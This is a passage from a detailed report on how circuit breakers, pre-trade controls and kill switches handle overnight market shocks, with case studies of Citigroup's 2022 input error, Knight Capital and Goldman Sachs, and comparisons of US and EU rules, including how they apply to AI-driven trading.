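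The market's fall on 27 October 1997 supports the magnet effect. The Dow's decline triggered a 30-minute halt at 2:36 p.m. When trading resumed, the index fell quickly to the second trigger, which closed the market for the day at 3:30 p.m. Many in the industry believed the two triggers were too close together and the threat of an early close had added to the selling. The exchanges later moved the levels further apart. Under today's rules, only a fall of 20% closes the market for the day. The working group said it had too little data to judge whether that level attracts selling.

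The evidence from March 2020 is mixed. The MIT Golub Center observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the 7% trigger. But the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, found in trade and quote data that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied a wider sample in *The magnet effect of price limits*, covering nine halts in six countries that month. They found that in most of them trading volume fell and the market became more stable as the halt approached.

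The working group also rejected the magnet effect, but its reasoning was poor. It noted that the index kept falling after the halts, to levels unrelated to any trigger. The theory concerns what happens before a halt, so prices afterwards are weak evidence against it. A better argument is that on 11 March the S&P 500 fell as much as 6.07% and then rebounded without reaching the 7% trigger.

Overnight shocks make the magnet effect especially hard to detect. On 16 March 2020, US shares traded for only about a second before the halt, so there is no run-up to study. Seoul's losses grew from 2% to 8% in two minutes, which looks like a magnet effect but could also be a correct reaction in an index dominated by two chip companies. To tell which it was, researchers would need to know who sold in those two minutes and whether they were reducing leveraged positions.

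### Cancelling trades afterwards

Price limits and trading halts don't stop every trade at a mistaken price. Exchanges can later cancel a trade as "clearly erroneous" if its price was so far from the market that it was obviously a mistake. NYSE cancelled thousands of trades this way after it skipped its opening auctions in January 2023. NYSE Arca's rules extend reviews of such trades to the overnight session, according to PolicyRisk.

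An exchange needs a reference price to decide which trades were mistakes, and the previous close may be out of date after overnight news. A trade that was not a mistake has to stand even if someone lost money on it, because otherwise sellers would ask for their shares back whenever the price rebounded.

Canceling trades can also hurt traders who did nothing wrong. Suppose an ETF worth $95 falls to $80 by mistake. A market maker buys 1,000 shares and sells $95,000 of futures to hedge against a fall in the market. An hour later the ETF is worth $100, and the exchange cancels the purchase. The market maker has lost about $5,000 on the futures and no longer has the shares whose gain would have covered the loss. A firm that fears this outcome may not buy at $80, although its bid would bring the price back.

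Price bands avoid the problem by preventing the trade, and the exchanges that run LULD believe it has reduced the harm from erroneous trades. A band also acts before other systems can copy the price. If Nextrade had cancelled the one-share trade in SK Hynix on 28 July, the liquidations on Hyperliquid would still have happened, because they were over within two minutes and took place on a platform where Nextrade has no authority.

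## Controls and kill switches inside trading firms

A trading firm can stop a bad order earlier than an exchange can, because the order passes through the firm's systems first. Pre-trade controls automatically check orders and can reject them before they leave the firm. If a faulty order gets through, a kill switch can cancel whatever has not yet traded and block new orders. Both tools suit malfunctions because they stop one firm's orders and leave the market open to everyone else.

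Trading firms' controls and kill switches are harder to use after overnight news. Limits based on the previous day's prices can reject sensible orders, and a kill switch leaves the firm with the positions it has already taken.

### An order's path to the exchange

Suppose a share closed at $50 and a program generates an order to buy 5,000 shares at up to $51. The firm's system checks the order against several limits. The limits in this example are invented, because regulators let each firm set its own numbers.

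| Check | Firm's limit | This order | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price collar | $47.50 to $52.50 | $51 | Passes |
| Maximum size | 10,000 shares | 5,000 shares | Passes |
| Maximum value | $400,000 | $255,000 | Passes |
| Message rate | 100 messages a second | 41st message this second | Passes |
| Position limit | 20,000 shares | Up to 21,000 shares, with earlier purchases and orders | Rejected |

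The price collar is a band around a reference price, here 5% on either side of the close. The limits on size and value catch mistakes such as an extra zero. The message limit catches a program stuck in a loop of sending and cancelling orders.

The order fails the last check because the firm already owns 12,000 shares and has unexecuted orders for another 4,000. Only a running total can catch this, because the order looks normal on its own. RTS 6, the European standard for algorithmic trading, requires firms to count each order towards their limits as soon as they send it. The UK version appears in *Resilience of Trading Systems* (2017), from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the UK's financial markets.

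A client that trades through a broker must also stay within the broker's credit limit, which caps how much the broker could lose if the client failed to pay. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) allow a broker to divide this limit between exchanges. A client with a $5 million limit might get $1 million on each of five exchanges. This keeps the total within the limit, but the client can run out of credit on Nasdaq while $4 million remains unused elsewhere.

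Exchanges offer their own checks. NYSE lets firms set limits on prices, duplicate orders and the rate of orders, but warns them not to rely on these alone. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* page describes some firms that relied too much on outside tools, either letting an exchange or alternative trading system set their limits or not understanding how a supplier's controls worked.

Large orders need an additional check because programs split them up. Suppose a typing error turns a sale of 10,000 shares into a sale of 1 million, and the program sells 100 shares at a time. Every piece passes a limit of 10,000 shares per order. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, expects firms to check the original order, each piece and the running total of the pieces (*Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, 2026). Checking the running total catches a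 program that keeps selling after it has completed the order.

### Price collars after a large overnight move

How well a collar works depends on its reference price. Suppose a share closed at $100 and bad news has lowered its value by 12%, to $88, before the open. The table compares three collars that each apply to both buy and sell orders.

| Order | 10% around the close ($90–$110) | 25% around the close ($75–$125) | 5% around the latest price ($83.60–$92.40) |
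|---|---|---|---|
| Sell at $88, correct | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| Sell at $76, a mistake | Rejected | Accepted | Rejected |
| Buy at up to $109, a mistake | Accepted | Accepted | Rejected |

The 10% collar rejects the sensible sale at $88 but accepts a bid at $109, 24% above what the share is now worth. Widening the collar to 25% allows the sensible sale, but also both mistakes. In a thin pre-market, a large bid at $109 can quickly buy all the shares offered near $88 and then fill at much higher prices.

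The collar around the latest price handles all three orders correctly, as long as that price is sound. If someone had just sold one share at $70 by mistake, the band would run from $66.50 to $73.50 and the collar would reject every sensible order. A firm can reduce this risk by ignoring very small trades or basing the band on current quotes.

FINRA recommends that firms have a substitute ready for missing reference data, and gives the best current quotes, the last sale and the previous close as examples. It also wants the controls to cover all trading sessions. The choice of substitute matters most at night, when few people are trading. Quotes are then most likely to be missing, and the previous close is easy to obtain but may be badly out of date.

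A price collar can't check a market order, because the order has no limit price. FINRA suggests blocking market orders that are large compared with the share's average daily volume, especially for thinly traded shares. The same approach makes sense for market-on-open orders. FINRA has also criticised firms for exempting some order types from their price controls, including limit orders for the closing auction.

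### Hard and soft blocks

A hard block rejects an order, and the trader cannot override it. A soft block displays a warning, and the trader can send the order anyway. A firm might set a soft block at $1 million and a hard block at $5 million, so that a $3 million order needs confirmation and a $6 million order is rejected. ESMA treats hard blocks as compulsory and strongly recommends soft ones.

ESMA counts a block as hard only if neither the trader nor the trading desk can remove it. Traders also must not get around a hard block by splitting a rejected order into smaller ones. For soft blocks, ESMA recommends making the trader take an active step, such as retyping the order's details, because people click through warnings without reading them. Several soft warnings in a row should alert the staff who monitor trading.

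After a big overnight move, a hard block may stop an order that the firm wants to send. RTS 6 allows an exception for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, if risk management staff verify it and a designated person authorises it. In the US, SEC staff allow a firm to raise a credit or capital limit after an order has hit it, provided the firm records its reasons. FINRA has found firms that changed limits without approval or had no procedure for restoring the old ones.

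Approving exceptions one at a time is slow when dozens of shares have moved by 12%. A firm that updates its reference prices before the open will need fewer exceptions.

Rejecting an order can also create a risk. In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at the closing price, to move a holding from another bank. The two orders should have cancelled each other out. Both exceeded the exchange's €20 million limit for a single order, so the exchange rejected them, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms.

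Citigroup's staff saw only the rejected purchase. They split it in two and entered an order for 2 million shares, with no price limit, in the closing auction. They noticed the rejected sale after the auction ended. The purchase had moved the price, the move reversed the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. The exchange's limit worked as designed, but it applied to each order separately even though the two were linked.

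### Citigroup's mistaken sale of 2 May 2022

Four years later, on 2 May 2022, a much larger error tested most of these controls at once when a trader at Citigroup's London trading unit typed a number into the wrong box. The error was not a reaction to overnight news.

The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes how a trader's input error created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. A client wanted to sell futures on a world share index, and the trader meant to hedge part of the resulting risk by selling $58 million of European shares. The trader entered 58 million as the number of index units, each worth about $7,684, instead of as the value in dollars.

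The trader checked only one field, which should have shown the basket's value. A price feed was down, and the system had replaced the missing price with −1. It multiplied this by 58 million units and displayed −58,000,000, the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the correct value.

At 8:56 a.m. a warning box appeared with 711 messages, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. The PRA counted 65 hard blocks, and the rest were soft. One soft block should have warned that the whole basket exceeded $100 million, but without the price feed it showed only that the value was unavailable. The trader overrode all the soft warnings with one click. A final box then showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

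| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled them | 58 | $248 billion |
| The execution system refused them | 7 | $7 billion |
| They began to trade, then the system suspended them | 242 | $163 billion |
| They stayed available to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The hard blocks stopped more than half of the basket by value but still let through over 3,000 times the intended sale. They applied a limit of $2 billion to each order. Citigroup's New York desk had introduced a hard block on the value of a whole basket in May 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the London desk had no such block. The FCA concluded that this control alone would have stopped the entire basket.

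The execution program was a VWAP algorithm, which spread the sales over the rest of the day and so left time to cancel most of them. Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the cancellation, about 24 times what the trader had intended but less than 1% of what the program had received.

Another control suspended trading in a share once its price had moved a set percentage since the order began. Citigroup had raised that percentage from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing more, and had not reviewed it since. On 2 May 2022 the control suspended only eight orders. The FCA found that a 5% setting would have suspended more and reduced the sales. Firms will be tempted to widen their limits after any violent overnight move. That may be right for the morning, but the limits have to be restored afterwards.

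Citigroup's monitoring staff did not catch the error. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and the team covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A separate risk team's system filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the basket.

Meanwhile, an index of continental European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of the start of the sales. Staff on the covering team did not at first connect the fall to their own firm's orders, and they called other desks and searched newswires for the reason.

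The trader found the mistake at 9:07 a.m. while looking at a risk report, which showed a growing short position of $800 million instead of a long position (one that gains when prices rise) of about $1.1 billion. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the basket at 9:10:30, nearly 14 minutes after the orders had begun to trade.

Citigroup lost $48 million on the incident. In May 2024 the FCA fined it £27,766,200 and the PRA fined it £33,880,000, a total of about £61.6 million. Both fines include a 30% discount for settling. The case was the PRA's first enforcement action under its algorithmic trading rules, according to 11KBW (2024), the chambers of a barrister who advised the regulator.

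The PRA's fine covered four years of weak controls as well as the error. For instance, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed a maximum order value in one quoting system 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval. The firm had also tested its systems one by one, without following an order through all of them. An end-to-end test might have revealed how a missing price affected the value on the trader's screen.

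Within two weeks of the error, Citigroup added the $4 billion basket limit in London, cut the limit per order from $2 billion to $250 million and returned the price-move setting to 5%.

### What a kill switch cancels

RTS 6 requires a firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it uses. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Staff can then stop one faulty algorithm and leave the others running.

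A trader or risk officer can use the firm's own kill switch. A broker can also use its switch on a client's orders, which the European requirement explicitly includes. Exchanges provide kill switches for their members too. NYSE's can cancel auction orders, ordinary orders and orders that otherwise remain in force until withdrawn, and it can block new orders or allow them again. An exchange's switch is a useful backup if a fault has also disabled the firm's own controls.

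Orders can also disappear without anyone pressing a button:

| Trigger | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Manual button | A person decides to cancel | The person may notice too late |
| Automatic limit | A system acts when trading passes a set amount | It can stop a firm that is trading correctly |
| Cancel-on-disconnect | The exchange cancels a firm's waiting orders when its connection drops | It does nothing about a faulty program that stays connected |

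Cancel-on-disconnect mainly protects market makers. Without it, if a market maker's computer crashed at 9:29 a.m., its old quotes could remain in the market with nobody able to update them. RTS 6 also requires a trading system to switch itself off after a strategy has run a set number of times, and to stay off until a designated employee turns it back on.

Nasdaq's guide to an older version of its kill switch describes an automatic limit. The exchange adds up the value of a firm's trades that day, plus its open orders if the firm wishes, and compares the total with a limit the firm has chosen. The calculation leaves out auction orders that accept any price.

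That exception matters at the open. Suppose a firm with a $10 million limit has traded $6 million and has $3 million in ordinary open orders. If a faulty program then sends a $5 million market-on-open order, the total that Nasdaq checks stays at $9 million. The total rises to $14 million only when the auction executes the order, and by then the firm can't cancel it.

The total also adds purchases and sales together instead of offsetting them. A market maker that buys $5 million of shares and sells $5 million has reached the $10 million limit with no position. On a morning as busy as 24 August 2015, a limit designed for ordinary days could shut down market makers whose programs were working properly.

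### What a kill switch leaves behind

A kill switch cannot undo a trade, so using it can leave a firm with an unhedged position. Suppose a program has bought 20,000 shares at $88, and its order to sell $1.76 million of index futures as a hedge is still waiting. The kill switch cancels the futures order, but the firm still owns the shares. If the share price and the market then both fall 5%, the firm loses $88,000, which the hedge would have roughly offset.

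Someone then has to decide whether to sell the shares at once, which may push the price down, or to hedge them and sell slowly. Either way, the firm needs to send new orders, which the kill switch may block. RTS 6 requires firms to have a way to manage the orders and positions that remain after a shutdown, and to shut down without disrupting the market.

From 9:25 a.m., Nasdaq does not let firms cancel auction orders. The ban presumably applies to kill switches too, so using one at 9:26 a.m. would leave a mistaken order in the auction.

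A kill switch that blocks all new orders could also make things worse by stopping the firm from offsetting the mistake with an opposite order before the 9:28 a.m. cut-off. Staff need to know before a crisis whether they can cancel orders without blocking new ones. The problem is smaller on NYSE, because traders can cancel auction orders until the share opens.

### What US and European rules require

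The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, in November 2010, six months after the US flash crash. It applies to brokers and dealers that have direct access to an exchange or an alternative trading system, or that provide such access to others. The EU's RTS 6 dates from 2017 and applies to investment firms that use algorithms to trade. The UK kept its own version after leaving the EU.

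The table compares the text of the US rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), with RTS 6.

| | US Rule 15c3-5 | RTS 6 |
|---|---|---|
| What machines must do before a trade | Reject orders that exceed credit or capital limits, have an unreasonable price or size, or look like duplicates | Apply price collars, maximum values and volumes, message limits and limits on repetition |
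| Kill switch | Not mentioned | Required by Article 12 |
| Who watches trading | Surveillance staff receive immediate reports of trades | The trader in charge and an independent risk function monitor in real time (Article 16) |
| Who can change the controls | Mainly the broker, which must keep direct and exclusive control of the financial limits | Exceptions need risk management's verification and a designated person's authorisation (Article 15) |
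| Yearly check | The firm reviews the controls and the chief executive certifies them | The firm assesses itself, internal audit checks the report if the firm has such a function, and senior management approves it |

The US rule covers more of the orders that people enter by hand than RTS 6 does. According to the SEC's staff, it applies to all orders, whether a trader types them or a computer generates them, and to market makers' quotes. RTS 6 applies to algorithmic trading. ESMA only encourages firms that trade without algorithms to adopt the same checks, though these firms still have a general duty to prevent mistaken orders.

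SEC staff have also rejected "chase and cancel", in which a firm lets an improper order reach the exchange and immediately tries to cancel it, because the order could trade first. For the same reason, a US firm cannot use a kill switch in place of pre-trade checks.

For overnight news, the biggest difference between Rule 15c3-5 and RTS 6 may be which instruments they cover. Rule 15c3-5 applies to shares on alternative trading systems as well as exchanges, so it covers the overnight session. Traders often respond to news about the whole economy first in ordinary futures, but the rule does not cover these, and a separate US regulator oversees them. RTS 6 requires pre-trade controls for all financial instruments a firm trades with algorithms, including futures.

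RTS 6 is also more specific about staff. A firm must monitor its trading whenever it is sending orders, so a European firm whose program trades US shares at 3 a.m. New York time needs someone watching it. Exchanges and regulators must be able to reach those people at any time, and the firm must test its out-of-hours contact procedures.

Once a year, firms must test whether their systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest volume of trades of the previous six months. The test is much easier after a quiet period than after a turbulent one, so a firm could pass it in a calm year and still be unprepared for an exceptionally busy open.

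### ESMA's briefing and trading by AI

ESMA and the EU's national regulators examined firms' pre-trade controls in 2024, after the flash crash in Nordic markets that coincided with Citigroup's sales. They found that most firms had made the controls part of their trading and risk management, but that practice varied and was not always robust. The review led to the briefing of 26 February 2026, which is not binding and is meant to help national regulators supervise firms consistently (ESMA, 2026).

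ESMA expects firms to base their limits on data, write down the reasons for them and record how often each one is triggered. A limit that never triggers may be too loose, like Citigroup's 15% setting, while traders may learn to ignore one that triggers every morning. ESMA also considers it good practice for firms to measure during the day how much their orders are moving prices, and to adjust the limits in response.

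It recommends testing controls after each change and before using them. Testing is difficult at 9 a.m. after a 12% overnight move, but a firm can prepare and test a second set of limits in advance for volatile mornings.

Neither RTS 6 nor the EU law behind it mentions AI, so ESMA applies the existing requirements to AI, starting with the definition of algorithmic trading. Trading is algorithmic if a computer sets an order's price, size or timing, even when a person has to approve the order before it goes out. RTS 6 therefore still applies if a firm adds an approval step to a language-model agent that makes those decisions. If the model only alerts a trader to an opportunity, and the trader places the order without an algorithm, that is not algorithmic trading.

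Some firms use AI to produce trading signals, such as a forecast that a share will fall, and an ordinary algorithm then turns these into orders without human involvement. ESMA wants firms to consider the full range of possible signals when they set their limits, and to consider whether the technology is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same answer to the same input. A firm can test how a deterministic program will respond to a given headline. A language model may answer differently each time, which makes limits on the resulting orders especially valuable, because they work however the model reached its answer.

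ESMA warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a major change that nobody has tested. It suggests that firms consider new tests whenever they retrain a machine-learning component. Compliance staff need at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work, and the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. ESMA doesn't specify how detailed that explanation must be.

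A firm that buys an algorithm from a supplier remains fully responsible for it. The firm needs access to test records and must be able to suspend trading without the supplier's consent. It can easily block an outside model's orders if they pass through its own systems, but getting detailed test records from the company that built the model could be much harder.

The EU's AI Act adds little for now. It sorts AI systems by risk, from prohibited uses to those with no special rules, and places its strictest obligations on permitted systems classed as high-risk. According to ESMA, algorithmic trading is not currently on the list of high-risk uses, although the list is reviewed each year. A system designed to interact directly with people may still have to meet disclosure requirements, which could cover an assistant that discusses trades with a bank's customers but probably not a program that communicates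 only with an exchange.

### The FCA's review of ten firms

The firms in the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls*, published on 21 August 2025, generally had better controls than Citigroup. The FCA examined ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, and found that all ten had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran the checks on an internal server that every order had to pass through, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm.

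Most of the weaknesses involved people and procedures. Some firms had not defined who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff understood them poorly. A few self-assessments left out parts of RTS 6, such as outsourcing or compliance staff training.

Firms also varied in how they tested their algorithms. The better ones used past periods of market stress and quickly added new periods as they occurred, while others tested a narrower range of conditions. Firms that used suppliers' algorithms relied on the suppliers' simulations, and some lacked a good technical understanding of how those algorithms had been developed. This lack of understanding could grow as firms adopt outside AI models.

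The FCA relied mainly on the firms' own assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings. It does not report testing their systems with faulty orders. The ten firms also specialise in this kind of trading, whereas Citigroup's error began on a bank's client desk, where a person typed an order into one system that passed it to another. The finding of adequate controls may not apply to banks with many linked systems.

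## Whether people can step in before the damage is done

When a faulty order gets past a firm's pre-trade controls, someone has to notice it and stop the program. In the best-documented cases at the open, people acted too slowly to prevent a large loss. Knight Capital, a US broker and market maker, took about 45 minutes to stop its program on 1 August 2012 and lost more than $460 million. At Goldman Sachs a year later, an employee lifted automatic blocks that had cut off faulty orders.

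People have a better chance of intervening in time after real news, because they often have hours before the open. They have to judge what the news is worth, which a simple automatic limit cannot do.

### The five stages of an intervention

Europe's RTS 6 standard sets a specific time limit for producing an alert, but not for acting on it. The UK text of Article 16, in the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, requires a firm's monitoring system to produce an alert within five seconds of the event. Staff must then respond "in a timely manner", and the firm must be able to take remedial action "as soon as possible".

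| Stage | What has to happen | Known times |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Someone notices unusual orders, trades or positions | Alert within 5 seconds under RTS 6; about 10 minutes for Citigroup's trader in 2022 |
| Diagnose | Staff find the cause | About 39 minutes for NYSE to discover its skipped auctions in 2023 |
| Obtain authority | Staff reach someone who may stop the program | RTS 6 requires only that they can do so "in time" |
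| Act | Someone cancels the orders or disconnects the system | About 1 minute for CME's staff in March 2020; 3.5 minutes for Citigroup's trader |
| Confirm | Staff check that the orders have stopped and count the trades | NYSE was still counting affected securities 83 minutes after the 2023 open |

These times come from different incidents, so adding them up would not give a typical total. They do show that the five-second alert is a small part of the delay.

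Under Article 16, the risk controller who monitors trading alongside the trader must not report to that trader and must be able to challenge them. The controller may work for an outside company.

If a program loses money at a steady rate, the cost of waiting is roughly:

loss = loss per minute × minutes until the orders stop

A firm that disconnects a program first and looks for the cause afterwards removes the diagnosis time from this calculation. Knight did the opposite.

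### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares. Its SMARS router split customers' orders into smaller pieces and sent them to exchanges. Knight changed the router in July 2012 to prepare for a new NYSE programme for individual investors' orders, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the count to an earlier point in the program and did not test Power Peg again. The new code reused the marker on orders that had once activated Power Peg. Knight intended to delete the old function at the same time, but the change went wrong:

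1. From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on the router's servers in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.
2. From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, a Knight system sent staff emails that reported the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the open. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
3. Seven servers processed the new orders correctly. The eighth received 212 orders and kept sending pieces of them to the market, because Power Peg no longer registered that they were complete.
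4. At the open, senior staff saw a large position building up. Their monitoring screen did not display the limits that applied, and its figures were late and inaccurate because of the heavy trading.
5. Staff looked for the fault while the router remained connected. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers then started to run Power Peg too.
6. Knight stopped the orders after about 45 minutes.

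By then the 212 orders had led to 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 of the companies and sold short about $3.15 billion in the other 74. For 37 of the companies, the share price moved more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume.

Knight had a price check that kept orders within 9.5% of the best quotes. It did not apply to orders that arrived before 9:30 for the opening auction, and all 212 orders were of this kind.

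The first email arrived almost an hour and a half before the open. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the incident if it had monitored these messages or had a second person check the installation. It also criticised Knight for having no procedures to guide staff during an incident and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule.

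### What a delay costs

Knight lost $460 million over 45 minutes, an average of about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. At that rate, it would have lost about $850,000 by the time an alert arrived at the five-second limit. If someone had disconnected the router after five minutes, the loss would have been about $51 million.

The real loss grew unevenly. The mistaken fix added more faulty orders partway through, and the final figure also depended on the prices at which Knight later closed its positions. The first seconds probably cost less than the average second.

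An automatic limit could have acted sooner than an alert. Knight's unwanted positions reached $6.65 billion, growing by an average of about $2.5 million a second. The account that collected them had a $2 million limit, which the faulty trades would have passed in less than a second at that rate, but Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could block orders.

Connecting it and enforcing a strict $2 million limit might have stopped correct trading on other days, because the account also held positions from other sources. A more precise control would have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. If a customer orders 1,000 shares and the router has already bought 1,000, any further purchase for that order is a mistake, whatever the price or the news.

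### Goldman Sachs, 20 August 2013

Goldman Sachs' error began with new software that matched customers' options orders with trades the bank was willing to make itself. The bank's own orders should have stayed inside the matching system until a customer's order matched them, according to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule*. A configuration error turned them into live orders priced at $1.

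The SEC (2015) found that Goldman sent about 16,000 of these orders to options exchanges in less than an hour before the open. Within minutes of the open, the orders had led to trades in about 1.5 million contracts. If an option is worth $5 a share and each contract covers 100 shares, a firm that sells one contract at $1 a share loses $400.

The bank had an automatic control for this kind of fault. It blocked further messages when the bank's systems sent options messages faster than a set rate. An employee in the unit that monitored trading systems lifted several blocks by hand because he believed he had the authority and nobody objected, according to The Star's *Goldman Sachs settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). Staff lifted blocks repeatedly before the open and for two minutes after it, SEC Actions reports. The SEC found that employees with responsibility for the blocks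 did not fully understand the bank's policies on them.

Goldman noticed the error before the open. It stopped creating the orders and began to cancel those it had sent, but did not finish in time. It lost $38 million, and could have lost $500 million if the options exchanges had not cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices.

A tighter price check would also have helped. Goldman allowed a much wider range of prices before the open than during regular trading. Similar limits in both periods would have caught thousands of the $1 orders. Wide limits can make sense after overnight news, but Goldman's limits let through prices that had nothing to do with news.

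Separately, Goldman calculated only every 30 minutes how much of its capital its trading was using, and had no automatic way to stop orders if the firm exceeded its limit. At Knight's average rate, a firm could build up $4.4 billion of unwanted positions in that time. Goldman paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

Both incidents were malfunctions, so stopping the orders at once would have been right, even before anyone knew the cause.

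### When the cause is real news

After real news, staff usually notice the price move at once, because many alerts go off and the headline is on every screen. Diagnosis is harder, because they have to check whether the news is true, whether their programs are using current prices, and whether the strategies still make sense.

The time available for this depends on when the news arrives:

| News arrives | Time until the 9:30 a.m. open | Earlier deadline | What staff can realistically do |
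|---|---|---|---|
| 8 p.m. | 13.5 hours | 9 p.m., when the new exchange session opens | Review each strategy, test new limits and hedge |
| 4 a.m. | 5.5 hours | Pre-market trading begins immediately | Switch off pre-market programs first, then review the rest |
| 9:20 a.m. | 10 minutes | 9:25 a.m., when Nasdaq stops cancellations | Cancel auction orders and load limits prepared in advance |
| 9:29 a.m. | 1 minute | Nasdaq's deadline has passed | Cancel NYSE auction orders and stop programs before continuous trading |

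The new trading hours shorten the first of these periods. Under the old hours, a firm that traded only on exchanges had eight hours, until 4 a.m., to respond to news that broke at 8 p.m. From 6 December 2026, a firm that takes part in the overnight session has one hour.

The two Nvidia announcements of November 2026 also left supervisors different amounts of time to prepare. Press reports about Jensen Huang appeared the evening before he resigned, so supervisors had all night. His return on 23 November became public during pre-market trading, which left less time before the open.

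### What a desk can do before the open

The simplest precaution is to lower position limits in proportion to the expected price swings:

new limit = old limit × usual daily move ÷ expected move

Suppose a market maker normally holds up to 20,000 shares in a $50 company whose price moves about 2% a day. A typical day's move against a full position costs it $20,000. If staff expect moves of 8% after the news, cutting the limit to 5,000 shares keeps the typical loss at $20,000. Estimating the size of the move is difficult, particularly in ten minutes.

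Some strategies need more than a lower limit. A common type of program bets that two competitors' shares will return to their usual price relationship. On the day of Huang's resignation, Nvidia fell while AMD rose. Such a program would have bought Nvidia and sold AMD short, even though the news gave a good reason for the gap. It would have been working as designed, but its assumption no longer held, so a person could reasonably have switched it off.

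A program that carries out a client's order raises a different problem, because the client may still want to trade. The broker can ask the client whether to continue, trade more slowly, or add a limit price. If the broker stops a pension fund's sale at $88 without asking and the price falls to $80, the fund has reason to complain.

Staff should also check that each program is using current data. In October 2011, Knight used test data in a weekend exercise, and its market-making desk mistakenly kept using them when trading began on Monday, losing nearly $7.5 million. Knight then made the desk's system stop quoting as soon as one of its quotes traded, but the SEC found that Knight still had no way to test whether its systems were relying on old data. After overnight news, a program still using yesterday's prices can make a similar mistake.

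With only ten minutes left, staff can do little of this from scratch, but they can switch to a second set of limits they have already tested, cancel unwanted auction orders, and turn off the few strategies most exposed to the news. Someone also has to decide in advance who may make these choices if the head of the desk is unavailable.

### When many market makers withdraw

A market maker that switches off protects itself, but other traders lose its bids. Suppose ten market makers each bid for 2,000 shares at $88 and 2,000 more at each dollar below that. An investor then sells 30,000 shares at whatever price is available.

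| Market makers still trading | Shares wanted at each price | Lowest sale price | Average sale price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten | 20,000 | $87 | $87.67 |
| Two | 4,000 | $81 | $84.73 |

The news and the sale are the same in both rows, but the price falls $6 further when eight firms have switched off. The lower price can trigger stop-loss orders and push the remaining two firms to their position limits, and those two may then withdraw as well.

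Each of the eight firms may have made a sensible decision on its own, but none could see how many others were about to do the same. The public data do not show whether the drop in waiting orders on 24 August 2015 came from people switching off programs or from programs reducing their own orders.

Article 16 of RTS 6 requires firms to be ready for an "orderly withdrawal" from the market where necessary, but does not define the term. A market maker whose program is working could reasonably reduce the size of its orders first, then widen its spread, and stop only if its losses approach a limit. A firm whose program is malfunctioning should stop without going through these steps first.

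An exchange-wide halt avoids part of the problem because everyone stops trading at once, so no market maker has to buy alone. The auction after the halt depends on enough market makers returning.

### Staffing the night

Intervening in night trading is harder at every stage because fewer people are at work. The Business Times reports that Nasdaq, NYSE and the broker Robinhood have advertised jobs to cover the new hours. One Nasdaq job runs from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m. and offers up to $10,000 towards student loans.

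Only 27% of brokers surveyed by the research firm Crisil Coalition Greenwich plan to extend their US trading desks' cover overnight. Most fund traders in the Bloomberg Intelligence poll opposed an all-night market, and staffing was one of their concerns. Morgan Stanley plans to offer overnight trading to institutions and other brokers. Fidelity decided not to offer it at first, to give its technology, risk management and support teams time to prepare.

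Speakers at the SEC's roundtable on 17 September 2026 also discussed staffing. Ryan O'Sullivan of BNP Paribas said that "zero people, no matter their age, want to work overnight" from a New York office. Todd Lopez of UBS joked that he had hoped to leave the problem to his successor. The agenda in Markets Media's *SEC* (2026) lists a panel on staffing, backup systems and shorter maintenance periods, with speakers from Nasdaq, Jane Street, Charles Schwab and other firms.

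Trading 23 hours a day, five days a week, adds up to 115 hours, compared with 80 for the existing sessions from 4 a.m. to 8 p.m. If each person works 40 hours a week, a firm needs about 2.9 people instead of two to keep one seat occupied. It needs almost six if a trader and an independent risk controller must both be present. These figures don't allow for holidays or illness.

A global firm can give some of the overnight monitoring to staff in Asia. In winter, the overnight session runs from 10 a.m. to 5 p.m. Singapore time, so staff there can watch it during their normal workday. They would need the authority to stop a program without waking someone in New York, and enough knowledge of the program to restart it.

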